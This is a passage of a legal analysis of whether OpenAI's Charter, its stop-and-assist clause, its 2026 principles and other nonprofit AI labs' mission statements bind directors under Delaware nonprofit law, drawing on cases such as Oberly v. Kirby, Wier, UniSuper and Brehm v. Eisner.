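# Can charters, pledges and public commitments legally bind the directors of nonprofit AI labs?

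## Which documents govern a nonprofit, and who can enforce them

A nonprofit corporation is a company without owners. It can earn money, but it cannot distribute profits to shareholders or members, and if it is a charity, it must use its assets for a charitable purpose. OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT, started as a nonprofit in 2015, and a nonprofit still controls the business. Besides the documents the law requires of every corporation, OpenAI has voluntarily published statements of how it intends to behave. In the best known, the OpenAI Charter of 2018, it promises that if another project that shares its values and takes safety seriously is about to build artificial general intelligence (AGI) first, OpenAI will drop out of the race against that project and help it instead. AGI is AI that outperforms people at most economically valuable work. Whether such a promise binds the directors depends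 on what kind of document contains it and who has the right to sue to enforce it.

The word "charter" has two meanings in this field. American lawyers often use it for the certificate of incorporation, the document that founders file with a state to create a corporation. OpenAI's Charter is a 2018 statement of principles on a website. Some texts use both senses. The memorandum of understanding that OpenAI signed with the California Attorney General (2025) (the "California MOU") refers to the "OpenAI Charter" in one paragraph and, in another, to the "PBC Delaware charter", which is the certificate of OpenAI's for-profit arm. *The Punctilio of Humanity* (Latsonas, 2026) quotes both the 2015 certificate and the 2018 principles and calls each of them the charter, so a reader could easily mistake OpenAI's "fiduciary duty to humanity" for a line in a state filing. From here on, "the Charter" means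 only the 2018 statement, and the filed document is called the certificate of incorporation.

### OpenAI's structure since 2015

OpenAI, Inc. has been a Delaware nonprofit since December 2015. *Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance*, a 2025 chapter in the *Harvard Law Review*, reproduces the purpose clause of its original certificate of incorporation, which was to fund "research, development and distribution of technology related to artificial intelligence" for the benefit of the public. By 2025 the mission was worded differently, as ensuring that AGI benefits all of humanity, and the California MOU treats the mission as part of the certificate.

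Donors didn't give enough money to fund research on this scale. In 2019 OpenAI created a for-profit subsidiary that could sell equity to investors and grant it to employees. Investors' returns were capped at up to one hundred times their investment, and the nonprofit's board kept control of the whole organization. According to Not For Private Gain, a campaign critical of OpenAI's later restructuring, the subsidiary also modified its duties by contract to put the mission and the Charter first.

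OpenAI adopted its present structure on October 28, 2025. The nonprofit took the name OpenAI Foundation, and the for-profit became OpenAI Group PBC (OpenAI PBC), a public benefit corporation, whose directors must balance stockholders' financial interests against a stated public benefit and the interests of people the company affects. Transformer's *What you need to know about the OpenAI restructure* reported that the change removed the profit caps, and all holders now have ordinary equity. According to OpenAI's *Our structure*, at closing the Foundation held a 26% stake worth about $130 billion, Microsoft held roughly 27%, and employees and other investors held the rest.

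The Foundation controls OpenAI PBC through special voting rights, not through its 26% stake. These rights let it appoint every PBC director and replace them at any time. But the two boards are nearly the same. Seven of the Foundation's eight directors at closing also sat on the PBC's board; the exception was Zico Kolter, who chairs the Foundation's Safety and Security Committee. OpenAI agreed to have a second Foundation-only director within a year. In September 2026, Not For Private Gain (2026) found that OpenAI had not yet named one and that two new directors had joined both boards. The overlap matters legally because a director who sits on both boards owes different duties on each.

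### The order of documents

A corporation's documents form a hierarchy, and a lower one cannot override a higher one. The Delaware Code's *General Corporation Law* expressly covers a nonprofit's two governing documents, the certificate and the bylaws (the internal rules on matters such as elections and meetings). Documents below these get their authority from the board's general power to manage the corporation and from ordinary contract law.

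| Document | Who adopts it | Who can change it |
|---|---|---|
| Statute | The state legislature | The state legislature |
| Certificate of incorporation | The incorporators, who file it with the state | A majority of the whole board, and the members too if the certificate requires their vote |
| Bylaws | The incorporators or the first directors | The voting members, and the board too if the certificate gives it that power |
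| Board resolution | The board | The board |
| Contract | The corporation and another party | Both parties together |
| Internal policy | The board or management | Normally whoever adopted it |
| Published statement | Anyone with authority to speak for the corporation | The corporation, at will |

A Delaware nonprofit's certificate of incorporation overrides its bylaws. The state's leading example is the Delaware Supreme Court's decision in *Oberly v. Kirby* (1991). Three siblings on the board of a charitable foundation had fallen out with their brother Fred, who controlled its membership. They used their power as directors to amend the bylaws so that only directors could be members, but the certificate gave existing members the power to elect new ones. The court held the new bylaw invalid because it contradicted the certificate, so Fred and his family, as the lawful members, could remove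 the three from the board.

Despite the certificate's rank, a nonprofit's board can amend it by a majority of all the directors under section 242 of Delaware's *General Corporation Law*, which expressly allows changes to the corporation's purposes. Founders can guard against this by writing in a requirement for members' approval or for a larger majority. A later board can remove a larger-majority requirement only by that same majority. Directors who amend the certificate are still bound by their duties as directors. In OpenAI's case, the state would also know beforehand, because the company promised Delaware advance notice of significant changes in governance.

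A contract ranks below the certificate, because directors cannot use one to authorize what the certificate forbids, but it is harder to undo than a resolution because the other side has to agree. For example, OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee gets its authority from a written consent of the nonprofit's board dated September 15, 2024. A written consent is a form of board resolution, so the board could take that authority back. The California MOU adds a contract between the Foundation and OpenAI PBC that gives the committee an effective right of approval over the PBC's safety and security actions. Most of the same people sit on both boards, so requiring both sides to agree is a weaker check than it would be between unrelated parties. The duty to notify the Attorney General of material changes probably does more to deter a quiet repeal.

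The lowest-ranking documents are a company's internal policies. These include governance guidelines, conflict-of-interest rules and safety frameworks, which are a lab's published rules on testing models and on when to withhold or halt them. Corporate law prescribes no procedure for issuing or withdrawing such policies. OpenAI's safety framework provides for a review at least once a year, and Not For Private Gain noted in September 2026 that the company had not revised it for 17 months. The statute's provisions on certificates and bylaws contain no rule that this lapse broke.

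Similar words can therefore have very different legal weight. *Public Good or Private Gain?* (Lévesque, 2026) records that the certificate of incorporation of Anthropic, the developer of Claude, includes the aim of developing advanced AI responsibly "for the long-term benefit of humanity." OpenAI's sentence about a primary fiduciary duty to humanity is in its Charter, which is not one of its governing documents. Anthropic serves here only as a contrast, because it is a public benefit corporation with no nonprofit above it. Its directors may weigh the public benefit against profit, and only stockholders with at least 2% of the shares or $2 million worth can sue them over that balance.

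### What a charity's directors owe

A fiduciary duty is a legal duty to act for the good of someone or something other than oneself. Directors have a duty of care, to inform themselves and decide attentively, and a duty of loyalty, to put the corporation ahead of their own interests. The State of Delaware's *The Delaware Way* explains that directors of a business owe both duties to the corporation and its stockholders. A charity has no stockholders, so its directors owe these duties to its purposes; the California MOU lists the nonprofit itself, the mission and the public beneficiaries as owed them. In *Oberly* the court looked to the certificate and bylaws for the extent of the duty, and held that those who control a charity have "a special duty to advance its charitable goals and protect its assets". An act that poses a "palpable and identifiable threat" to those goals is beyond the corporation's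 powers. Short of that, judges will not second-guess the wisdom of a decision that is valid on its face, just as they would not in a business. A charity's directors therefore owe a strict duty to a purpose that may be very broadly worded, and have wide freedom in deciding what serves it.

### Who can sue

Enforcing a nonprofit's purpose in court requires someone with standing, which is the right to bring a particular claim. According to the Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025), the beneficiaries of OpenAI's nonprofit are "all of humanity". Delaware law makes the state's attorney general their representative.

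The Delaware Court of Chancery explained the reasons in *Wier v. Howard Hughes Medical Institute* (1979). Howard Hughes had founded the institute as a charitable corporation, with himself as sole trustee, and died in 1976 without naming a successor. Two years later its executive committee amended the certificate to abolish the trustee's office and take over his powers. Both the attorney general and the administrator of Hughes's estate sued. The court dismissed the administrator from the case, holding that the attorney general has the exclusive power to enforce charitable trusts. It reasoned that a charity's beneficiaries are a large and shifting class, and that trustees would face constant vexatious litigation if any of them could sue. A founder's estate had no better claim to sue once the founder had given the money away. Donors generally cannot sue either, although gifts for a stated mission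 raise further arguments.

Delaware's own attorney general pointed out the weakness of this arrangement in *Oberly*, objecting that beneficiaries should not have to depend on "the inclination and budget of a public official". The Delaware Supreme Court answered that state law still puts the burden on that official. It added that an attorney general who leaves a conflicted transaction unchallenged in effect ratifies it on the beneficiaries' behalf.

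Every state's attorney general supervises charities in a similar way, a role the nonprofit-law scholar Evelyn Brody traces to the English view of the sovereign as father of the country. California's statute also covers out-of-state nonprofits that do business or hold assets there, so OpenAI answers to the attorneys general of both Delaware and California. Both have preferred to negotiate so far. Delaware's Kathy Jennings opened her review on October 9, 2024, hired independent counsel and a financial adviser, and ended the review a year later with a statement of no objection in return for commitments on governance and safety. The negotiations produced terms that look enforceable, but no judgment about what OpenAI's purpose requires.

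Directors can sue too. In *Oberly*, the court accepted the siblings' right to challenge Fred's conduct as a fiduciary even though they had already lost their seats. It considered only whether his conduct had harmed the foundation and its beneficiaries or personally benefited him or his family, not whether it was unfair to the siblings. Sitting directors also have quicker options than a lawsuit, such as dismissing the chief executive, as OpenAI's board did to Sam Altman in November 2023. One of the directors later defended the dismissal as serving the nonprofit's mission. Employees threatened to leave for Microsoft, Altman returned within days, and most of the directors who had voted against him lost their seats.

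Members provide an outside check on a nonprofit's board only if they are distinct from the directors. The Kirby foundation's members elected and removed its directors, and the court compared them to stockholders, which gives a member a much stronger position in a dispute than an outsider has. But many nonprofit boards choose their own successors. If neither the certificate nor the bylaws of such a nonprofit define its members, the Delaware Code treats the people entitled to elect the board as the members, so the directors are also the members.

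Courts in a number of states also allow suits by people with a "special interest" in a charity, meaning a stake that sets them apart from the general public. The usual example is a small, identifiable group, such as the residents of a charitable home that its trustees want to close. *Wier*'s language of exclusive power offers little support for such suits in Delaware. They would be especially hard to bring against a charity meant to benefit all of humanity, because almost any harm a plaintiff could describe would be shared by everyone. An employee or business partner with a specific grievance would do better to rely on a contract, if there is one.

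### Creating a duty and proving one

The siblings in *Oberly* also relied on a letter from their father, which is the closest thing in the case to a published pledge. In the letter, written in 1966, he expressed the wish that members of the family would be interested in managing the foundation "down through the generations". The siblings cited it to show that Fred had a duty to treat them better. The court said the letter had no legal significance, because their father or grandfather could have written a place for every Kirby into the corporate documents and neither had done so. It added that if the certificate had been ambiguous on this point, the letter might have helped to resolve the ambiguity.

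That answer separates two uses of an outside text. The text may create a duty, so that breaking it is a legal wrong in itself, or it may be evidence of purpose that helps a court decide what a duty in the certificate requires. Someone who argues that OpenAI's directors must stop competing with a rival and assist it because the Charter promises this has to identify the statute, governing document, contract or trust that gives the promise legal force. Someone could instead cite the Charter as evidence of how OpenAI itself understood its purpose of benefiting humanity, and argue that racing a safer rival would betray that purpose. The Charter doesn't have to be binding for this second argument, but the purpose clause must leave some room for interpretation, and the directors can respond with evidence of their own. The father's letter failed in both uses because no governing document had adopted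 it and the certificate left no gap for it to fill.

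## What the OpenAI Charter and similar documents promise

The OpenAI Charter is an 18-sentence web page with an introduction and four principles. OpenAI published it in April 2018, before it had a for-profit arm. It is unclear who adopted the Charter, or by what act. The page has no date or signature and mentions no board vote. It credits "feedback from many people internal and external to OpenAI", which is equally consistent with a formal resolution of the directors and a text that staff drafted and posted. AGORA, a public archive of AI policy documents, labels its entry *OpenAI Charter* "enacted by a private-sector company", but that is a database category and does not identify who at OpenAI adopted the Charter.

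It has also become less clear who is making the promises. The Charter's promises are made by "we" or "OpenAI", which in 2018 could only mean the nonprofit. When the for-profit subsidiary followed in 2019, OpenAI announced that all investors and employees sign agreements putting the subsidiary's "obligation to the Charter" first, even at the expense of their financial stake. The campaign Not for Private Gain (2025) quoted that announcement in an open letter to the attorneys general of California and Delaware. In the California MOU of October 2025, OpenAI and the California Attorney General agreed that OpenAI PBC will publish the Charter, which they described as the principles "the PBC will use to execute the Mission". The Charter now describes how both the nonprofit and the PBC it controls will act.

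### Commitments, intentions and descriptions

In some of the Charter's sentences OpenAI commits itself to something. In others it states an intention, with verbs such as "will", "seek" and "strive", and the rest are descriptions, beliefs or forecasts. Sorted by wording, the main points are these:

| Part of the Charter | Commitments | Intentions | Descriptions, beliefs and forecasts |
|---|---|---|---|
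| Introduction | Follow the principles below | Try to build safe AGI, but count the mission as fulfilled if OpenAI's work helps others do so | The mission is to ensure that AGI benefits all of humanity |
| Broadly distributed benefits | Use any influence over AGI's deployment for the benefit of all; avoid enabling uses that harm humanity or unduly concentrate power | Always act diligently to minimize conflicts of interest | OpenAI's primary fiduciary duty is to humanity; it will need substantial resources |
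| Long-term safety | Do the research required to make AGI safe and promote its adoption; stop competing with and start assisting a suitable project that is close to AGI | Work out the specifics case by case | A late race could leave too little time for precautions |
| Technical leadership | None | Strive to lead in areas that suit the mission and OpenAI's expertise | OpenAI must be at the cutting edge to be effective |
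| Cooperative orientation | Provide public goods that help society on the way to AGI | Cooperate with other institutions and seek to build a global community | OpenAI publishes most of its research but expects to publish less |

Five of the 18 sentences contain "commit" or "committed". One is the introduction's "we commit to the following principles", and a strict reader could argue that it turns everything below it into a commitment. The argument works for the promise to minimize conflicts of interest, which OpenAI can keep or break, and the words "always" and "diligently" already bring that sentence close to a commitment. It doesn't work for the claim that policy and safety advocacy alone "would be insufficient", because that is a belief about the world rather than something OpenAI could carry out.

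The introduction is unclear about how firm the Charter is. OpenAI says it reflects a "strategy" refined over two years, and organizations normally expect to revise their strategies. But in the next sentence OpenAI says the Charter will guide the organization throughout the development of AGI, which suggests the document is meant to last.

OpenAI's commitment to use its influence over AGI's deployment for the benefit of all applies only once OpenAI has such influence. The commitment to avoid enabling harmful uses already applies, because it covers "AI or AGI", and it is probably the broadest promise in the Charter that OpenAI could break today. The word "unduly" weakens the commitment to avoid enabling uses that concentrate power, because it allows some concentration without defining how much is too much.

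The Charter's most legal-sounding sentence, "Our primary fiduciary duty is to humanity," states that a duty exists rather than promising to accept one. It is also imprecise, because fiduciary duties in a corporation fall on directors and officers, while "our" seems to cover the whole organization, and "primary" implies lesser duties that OpenAI doesn't list. Sam Altman was more careful when he told Congress in May 2023, as quoted in Not for Private Gain, that each director must perform their fiduciary duties in furtherance of the mission, and that the nonprofit's principal beneficiary is humanity, not OpenAI's investors.

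The OpenAI Charter's commitment to do "the research required to make AGI safe" is demanding if one takes "required" literally. But the Charter, which is separate from OpenAI's safety framework, sets no budget, deadline or test of safety for that research, so an outsider would struggle to show that OpenAI had done too little.

The technical leadership principle contains no commitment, but it is in tension with the promise to step aside. A lab that believes it must be at the cutting edge to have any effect always has a reason to keep competing. The Charter's introduction offers a way to reconcile the two, since OpenAI says there that it will also "consider our mission fulfilled if our work aids others" to build safe and beneficial AGI. Not for Private Gain reads the Charter this way, arguing that building AGI is one means to the mission and must give way when the two conflict. It quotes OpenAI's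 president, Greg Brockman, in support, as saying that the goal is for AGI to go well for the world, not for OpenAI to be the one to build it.

In its 2018 Charter, OpenAI committed to providing public goods, which then included publishing most of its research, but it warned in the same passage that safety and security concerns would reduce its publishing. Publishing less is therefore not by itself a breach of the Charter. A critic would have to show that OpenAI had also stopped sharing the safety, policy and standards research that it expected to become more important.

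### The stop-and-assist clause

The stop-and-assist clause is the most specific promise in the Charter because it sets out what OpenAI will do if "a value-aligned, safety-conscious project comes close to building AGI before we do".

The clause specifies that the project must be both value-aligned and safety-conscious, and that OpenAI must both stop competing with it and assist it. The introduction's definition of AGI requires such systems to be "highly autonomous". OpenAI's stated reason for the clause is its fear that the last stage of development will become a race without time for adequate precautions. The clause makes no exception for the cost of stopping or for the interests of investors, though the nonprofit had no investors in 2018.

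Much more is undefined:

- "Value-aligned" and "safety-conscious" have no test. The values might be those of OpenAI's mission or something broader. A published safety policy might be enough to make a project safety-conscious, or it might take a long record of caution.
- "Project" could mean a company, a university group or a government program, in any country.
- "Close" has only an example, "a better-than-even chance of success in the next two years". OpenAI writes that a "typical" trigger "might be" of this kind, so the figure illustrates the idea without setting a threshold. It is also a forecast, and well-informed people could put the odds on either side of 50% with no way to settle the matter at the time.
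- "Before we do" is ambiguous. It could mean that the rival comes close before OpenAI comes close, or that the rival is on course to build AGI before OpenAI builds it. If OpenAI got close first and a rival then overtook it, the clause would apply only on the second reading.
- Nobody has the job of deciding whether the conditions are met. It could fall to the board, the chief executive or an outside panel.
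- "Competing" might cover only the training of more advanced models, or also selling products and recruiting the same researchers.
- "Assisting" could range from sharing safety research to handing over staff, computing power and the trained models themselves. The Charter sets no amount and no duration.

OpenAI left these details to "case-by-case agreements", so part of the promise depends on the other project. OpenAI could stop competing on its own, but it can't assist a project that refuses its help, and a rival with secrets to protect might well refuse. It is also unclear whether OpenAI would have to stop competing as soon as the conditions were met or only after the two sides had agreed on terms. In the second case, a slow negotiation could postpone the whole commitment during the race that the clause is meant to prevent.

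The clause requires only that OpenAI stop competing with "this project", but summaries tend to make it stronger. Not for Private Gain describes it as a commitment to stop trying to build AGI in these circumstances. The campaign's reading is reasonable, since OpenAI could hardly keep racing other labs to AGI without also racing the leader. Euronews (2026) describes the clause as a promise to put a stop to OpenAI's own models, which goes further than the text because OpenAI could keep running models that have no bearing on who builds AGI first.

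### The principles of April 2026

On April 26, 2026, OpenAI published a new set of principles under its chief executive's name. Altman (2026), in *Our principles*, repeats the mission of ensuring that AGI benefits all of humanity and lists five principles:

- democratization, which means resisting the concentration of power in a few hands;
- empowerment, which means giving people useful tools and wide freedom in using them;
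- universal prosperity, which he links to cheap and plentiful computing power;
- resilience, which means working with companies, governments and society against new risks;
- adaptability, which means changing positions as OpenAI learns more.

Altman's document contains neither the Charter's stop-and-assist promise nor its sentence about fiduciary duty. The nearest equivalent is under resilience, where Altman says he expects periods in which OpenAI will need to collaborate with governments, international agencies and "other AGI efforts" to sufficiently solve serious problems "before proceeding further with our work".

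This is weaker than the 2018 clause in most respects. It states an expectation rather than a commitment, no specified event triggers it, and OpenAI resumes its own work at the end instead of helping another project. It is wider in one respect, because OpenAI might hold back even if no rival were ahead, and for societal problems as well as technical ones. The word "committed" appears only once in the new text, in a closing line about doing OpenAI's part to make the future better than the past, a promise nobody could test.

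Altman doesn't mention the Charter or give a reason for leaving the clause out. A post on his personal blog that month, which Euronews reported, suggests a possible reason. He compared AGI to a "ring of power" that makes people do crazy things, and wrote that the only solution was to share the technology broadly so that no one has the ring. The 2018 clause supports a single project reaching AGI first, provided that the project is careful. For someone who mainly worries that one group will hold too much power, putting a second leading lab behind the first could make matters worse. This is an inference, but it would explain why he left out a promise that once looked like a safeguard.

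OpenAI never took the Charter down, so the evidence is less definite than Euronews's conclusion that OpenAI would no longer step aside. The wording on OpenAI's website in August 2026 matched the copy that AGORA had archived before the new principles came out. In September, Not For Private Gain confirmed that the Charter was still posted with the stop-and-assist clause. The California MOU requires OpenAI to publish the Charter, which gives it a reason to keep the Charter up whatever its leaders now think of it.

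In its public policy agenda of June 2026, OpenAI (2026) said that the five newer principles guide its work and did not mention the Charter. *People must remain in control of the future*, which Altman and Brockman published for OpenAI on November 30, argues for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people and proposes a starting point for shared safety standards. Such standards would restrain every lab that accepted them, whereas in the Charter only OpenAI promised to give way to another project.

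OpenAI therefore has two lists of principles on its website, both attached to the same mission. One can read them together, since nothing in the 2026 list prevents OpenAI from stepping aside for a rival, or read the second as having replaced the first in practice. Altman's promise that OpenAI will be transparent about "when, how, and why our operating principles change" supports the first reading, because a company that kept this promise would have announced the end of its best-known commitment. But OpenAI has shown few signs that it considers the step-aside clause still in force. Not For Private Gain found that the company had given little public indication of how it regards the obligation, and asked it to use its first annual report on the mission to confirm the commitment and describe its preparations for carrying it out. Leaving the clause out of a later list does not repeal it, and whether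 the board could formally repeal the Charter is a separate question.

### Other nonprofit labs

Other nonprofit labs describe their missions in more general terms. Ai2, the Seattle research institute that Microsoft co-founder Paul Allen set up in 2014, has stated its mission as building breakthrough AI to solve the world's biggest problems. EleutherAI, which began in 2020 as an online group of volunteers and later became a nonprofit, has described itself as a lab that studies the interpretability and alignment of large models, meaning how they work inside and how to make them behave as intended. Both are known for releasing models together with their training data, but these mission statements contain no promise to keep doing so.

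LawZero, which the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio launched in Montreal in 2025, uses wording closer to an obligation. It introduced itself as committed to research and technical solutions for AI that is safe by design. But this is a commitment to a field of work, much like OpenAI's commitment to do safety research, and LawZero could meet it in many ways. All three statements are worded as aims. A director who ignored one entirely would be easy to criticize, but none of the statements specifies an event, such as a rival's approach to AGI, after which the lab must take a particular action.

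## Whether breaking a published commitment breaches directors' duties

Because OpenAI's stop-and-assist clause specifies both an event and a response, it is the promise in the Charter that OpenAI could most clearly break. But a broken promise is not automatically a breach of fiduciary duty, which is what an attorney general would have to prove to hold the directors responsible. The best argument for a breach has four steps:

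1. The directors of a charity must advance its charitable purpose.
2. OpenAI's board published the Charter as its account of how OpenAI would advance that purpose.
3. The commitment to stop competing and start assisting still stands.
4. Directors who ignore the commitment therefore disregard the purpose, and so breach their duty.

On this argument, the duty comes from the certificate of incorporation, and the Charter only supplies detail that the purpose clause lacks. In May 2025 Not For Private Gain went further and told the attorneys general of California and Delaware that they could already enforce OpenAI's adherence to the Charter as well as the mission. It relied on the operating agreement of OpenAI's for-profit subsidiary, which put the Charter's principles ahead of profit, and on the nonprofit's full control of that subsidiary. The subsidiary became OpenAI PBC five months later, so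 a claim today would depend much more on the duties of the nonprofit's own directors.

### The duty to advance the purpose

A charity's directors must advance its purpose, which the Delaware Supreme Court called a "special duty" in *Oberly v. Kirby*. The case also involved a clear breach of a specific obligation. The Kirby foundation's certificate required it to have at least three members at all times, and required the remaining members to fill vacancies "as soon as practicable". After his father's death, Fred Kirby was the only member for eleven years because, he said, he couldn't decide who was best qualified. The court held that eleven years was clearly too long under such mandatory wording, and said that a timely suit to compel appointments would have succeeded. By the time his siblings sued, he had appointed his wife and four children, so the court had no appointments left to order.

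OpenAI's directors have a duty to pursue its mission, but the mission contains few specific instructions and no equivalent of the three-member rule. Ensuring that AGI benefits all of humanity is compatible with building AGI, helping someone else build it, and campaigning for everyone to slow down.

Delaware judges also separate what directors should do from the test a court applies when someone sues them. Open Casebook's *Fiduciary Duties of Directors*, a set of teaching materials, introduces the distinction with the Court of Chancery's 2013 decision in *Trados*. The usual test is the business judgment rule, a presumption that directors acted in good faith, on adequate information and in the honest belief that they were serving the corporation. The State of Delaware describes the rule as deference to directors who act loyally and carefully. A plaintiff who can't overcome the presumption loses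 even if the decision was poor. *Oberly* extended this deference to charities.

### Whether the Charter is the board's own and still in force

The argument works only if the Charter is the board's account of how to pursue the mission, and it is unclear whether the directors ever voted on it. Directors who wanted to disown the Charter by saying that the staff wrote it would now have a weak defense, because the subsidiary's operating agreement referred to "the OpenAI, Inc. Charter", using the nonprofit's legal name. The nonprofit also endorsed the Charter in its memorandum with the California Attorney General.

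A better answer for directors is that the Charter describes one way of pursuing the mission and OpenAI may find others. OpenAI itself called the Charter a strategy. Similarly, a charity that publishes a plan to fight malaria with bed nets doesn't breach its duty by switching to vaccines.

A critic could reply that the stop-and-assist clause is an unusual kind of strategy. OpenAI wrote it for the time when competition would make caution hardest, and such a precaution does little good if the board can drop it then. OpenAI seemed to accept this reasoning in 2019. Not For Private Gain quotes its announcement that it was committed to its mission "legally and personally", however the world might change. This is a good reason for the directors to keep the promise but a weaker reason for a court to enforce it, because the legal commitment OpenAI described was to the mission, which leaves the question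 of whether the mission requires what the Charter promises.

OpenAI's stop-and-assist commitment probably still stands, since OpenAI has never withdrawn it. When Not for Private Gain compared OpenAI's safeguards before and after the October 2025 restructuring, it listed the commitment as surviving, along with the rest of the Charter. But the board may be free to withdraw the commitment at any time, which limits how much its survival helps the argument.

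### From a policy to a duty

The weakest step is the last one, from ignoring the commitment to disregarding the purpose. Section 141(a) of Delaware's General Corporation Law puts the board in charge of the corporation's affairs except where the statute or the certificate of incorporation provides otherwise, and sections 114 and 141(j) extend this scheme to nonprofits. Founders may limit the directors' powers in the certificate under section 102(b)(1), and section 109(b) allows bylaws about those powers too. People who want to bind later directors can therefore use the certificate or the bylaws, but not a web page. Since 2024, section 122(18) has also let a corporation accept limits on its board in a contract with stockholders, but the Charter is a one-sided statement to which no stockholder is a party.

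*UniSuper Ltd. v. News Corporation* (Delaware Court of Chancery, 2005) shows the danger of settling for a policy. In 2004 News Corporation, Rupert Murdoch's media company, wanted to move its legal home from Australia to Delaware and needed the votes of its public shareholders. Australian pension funds worried about "poison pills", devices that boards use to make a hostile takeover too expensive. Delaware law, unlike Australian law, lets a board adopt one without asking shareholders. The funds' adviser asked the company to require a shareholder vote on poison pills in its certificate of incorporation. According to the investors, the company replied that there was no time to draft such a provision and offered a board policy instead, under which any pill would expire after a year unless shareholders approved it.

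The shareholders voted for the move on October 26. Thirteen days later Liberty Media emerged as a possible hostile bidder. The board adopted a poison pill and announced that whether it followed its policy would depend on the circumstances. A year later it extended the pill without a shareholder vote.

The investors sued. The court agreed with News Corporation that board policies are "typically revocable by the board at will", because a board that can adopt a policy must also be able to rescind it. It let the investors pursue claims for breach of contract and promissory estoppel, a rule under which a court may enforce a promise that someone reasonably relied on to their loss. It dismissed the claim that the directors had breached their fiduciary duties, as well as the claims of fraud and misrepresentation. It also wondered why sophisticated investors had accepted a policy, "a more transitory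 right", when three other protections from the same negotiations had gone into the certificate.

*UniSuper* was an early ruling on whether the case could proceed, and it does not establish that breaking a policy can never breach a fiduciary duty. But the case was allowed to proceed because of an alleged bargain to keep the policy in place. The court said that if the company had only announced a policy, it would have been inclined to dismiss the claim of a written contract. Earlier that year, in a case about a General Motors dividend policy, the court said that if the policy had only the effect of a board resolution, the board could presumably rescind it with another resolution. The Charter may not have been adopted by board resolution at all.

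The Delaware Supreme Court raised a further difficulty in *Brehm v. Eisner* (2000), where it said that ideals of good governance are highly desirable but "do not define standards of liability". Disney had hired the Hollywood agent Michael Ovitz as its president in 1995 and parted with him 14 months later, on terms that the suing stockholders valued at more than $140 million. They alleged that nobody had worked out beforehand what an early departure would cost. The court called the boards' processes, as alleged, "casual, if not sloppy and perfunctory", but it upheld the dismissal of the complaint while allowing the stockholders to rewrite part of it.

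Someone suing over the Charter could try to distinguish *Brehm* in two ways. First, the ideals in that case were general notions of how a good board behaves, whereas OpenAI wrote the Charter for itself and tied it to its mission. Second, the court said that stockholders who dislike a board's conduct can vote the directors out, press for reform or sell their shares, but a charity has no stockholders. Both points have some force, and an attorney general would probably also escape the strict pleading rules that applied to the Disney stockholders because they were suing on the company's behalf. But neither point makes a published aspiration a binding rule. The court in *Oberly* knew that the Kirby foundation had no stockholders and still declined to second-guess its fiduciaries' valid decisions.

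To show that directors who broke the commitment also breached their duties, a plaintiff would have to prove that continuing to compete was itself a "palpable and identifiable threat" to the mission, the test in *Oberly*. If it was, continuing to compete would be a breach even if OpenAI had never published the Charter. The Charter would matter as evidence of what the purpose clause means and what the directors knew.

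### Narrower claims that may survive

Directors can also breach their duties even if the Charter isn't binding. *Fiduciary Duties of the Board of Directors* (2023), a practice note for lawyers, has separate headings for good faith, obedience to the law and disclosure. The Charter could serve as evidence in four kinds of claim.

**Bad faith.** After the Disney stockholders rewrote their complaint, the case went to a 37-day trial. The Delaware Supreme Court ruled for the directors on appeal in 2006, but it confirmed that a director acts in bad faith by intentionally failing to act in the face of a known duty. OpenAI's directors have a duty to advance the mission. The Charter creates no duty of its own, but it can help prove what the directors knew. It warns of the dangers of a race in the late stages of AGI development, so a director who had read it could hardly claim that nobody had thought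 of them. A plaintiff would still need evidence of the directors' state of mind, such as a message in which one of them admits that the mission calls for dropping out of the race and proposes to continue anyway.

Proving bad faith also affects the remedy. Section 102(b)(7) of the Delaware Code lets a corporation use its certificate of incorporation to excuse directors from paying damages for carelessness, but not for disloyalty, bad faith or a knowing violation of law. A board with that protection might face an injunction for a careless decision without its directors owing damages.

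Under *Brehm*, directors must consider all material information that is reasonably available, but they are liable for **an uninformed decision** only if they were grossly negligent. The stop-and-assist clause gives a better-than-even forecast as an example of a trigger, so an estimate of a rival's chances of success looks like material information. A board would have trouble explaining why it never asked its researchers for one.

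Directors who did ask for advice would be in a strong position. Section 141(e) of the Delaware Code protects directors who rely in good faith on officers, employees or carefully chosen experts. The presumption that directors had properly relied on an expert defeated the Disney complaint, even though the court accepted that the cost of Ovitz's severance was important and easy to calculate. To overcome that presumption, a plaintiff would have to show, for example, that the directors didn't really rely on the advice, that the expert was chosen carelessly, or that the missing information was so obvious that overlooking it was grossly negligent whatever the expert said.

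**Conflicts of interest.** If OpenAI stopped competing, OpenAI PBC's stockholders would probably lose a great deal of money. A Foundation director who owned shares would have a personal reason to keep competing, and one who also sat on the PBC's board would owe duties to both organizations. *Oberly* involved a similar overlap. Fred Kirby was president of the foundation's board and chairman of Alleghany, whose stock made up 80% of the foundation's assets. All four of the foundation's directors also held large blocks of Alleghany stock. The foundation swapped its Alleghany stock for American Express shares that Alleghany owned. The court upheld the swap as fair because the two sides had exchanged the shares at market prices.

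A decision to keep racing toward AGI has no market price, so its fairness would be much harder to demonstrate. Section 144 of the Delaware Code can also protect a conflicted transaction if directors who have no stake in it approve it. If most of the board is conflicted, a committee of at least two disinterested directors must approve it. Section 144 did not apply directly to charities when *Oberly* was decided, so the court borrowed its standards, but section 114 now appears to extend most of section 144 to nonprofits. In September 2026, the Foundation had only one director who was not also on the PBC's board, so it could not have formed such a committee if sitting on both boards were enough to disqualify a director. Whether it is enough may depend on the decision and on what each director owns.

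The best outside text for this claim is OpenAI's 2019 announcement, rather than the Charter. The announcement, quoted in *Not For Private Gain*, promised that only directors without a financial stake could vote where investors' interests and the mission might conflict. The board could presumably change that policy too, but it is good evidence that OpenAI recognized the conflict. It is harder to base the claim on pressure from other people. *Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance* argues that the main threat to an AI company's mission comes from "superstakeholders", such as employees and suppliers with large stakes in its future profits. A director who gives in to them may be making a bad decision, but doesn't have a conflict of interest merely because the superstakeholders do.

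Directors have to be honest with one another. When OpenAI's board dismissed Sam Altman in 2023, it complained that he had not been "consistently candid" with its members, according to *OpenAI Has the Person to Curb Its Wild Spending* (Olson, 2026). If an executive on the board told the other directors that no rival was close, while holding an internal forecast that one was, they would have a much stronger grievance than they would over a broken pledge. The Charter would help show why the forecast mattered.

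But dishonesty alone may not be enough to win. Fred's siblings accused him of falsifying the minutes of a board meeting. The Delaware Supreme Court said that this could breach a director's duty of candor in some circumstances, but rejected the claim because nobody had shown that the minutes deceived anyone or harmed the foundation. Members of the public suing for fraud could prove what OpenAI wrote from its website, but they would usually also have to prove that OpenAI knew the statement was false or never meant to keep the promise. They would come closest to proving this if the board had privately abandoned the clause and left it online.

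### One commitment and three boards

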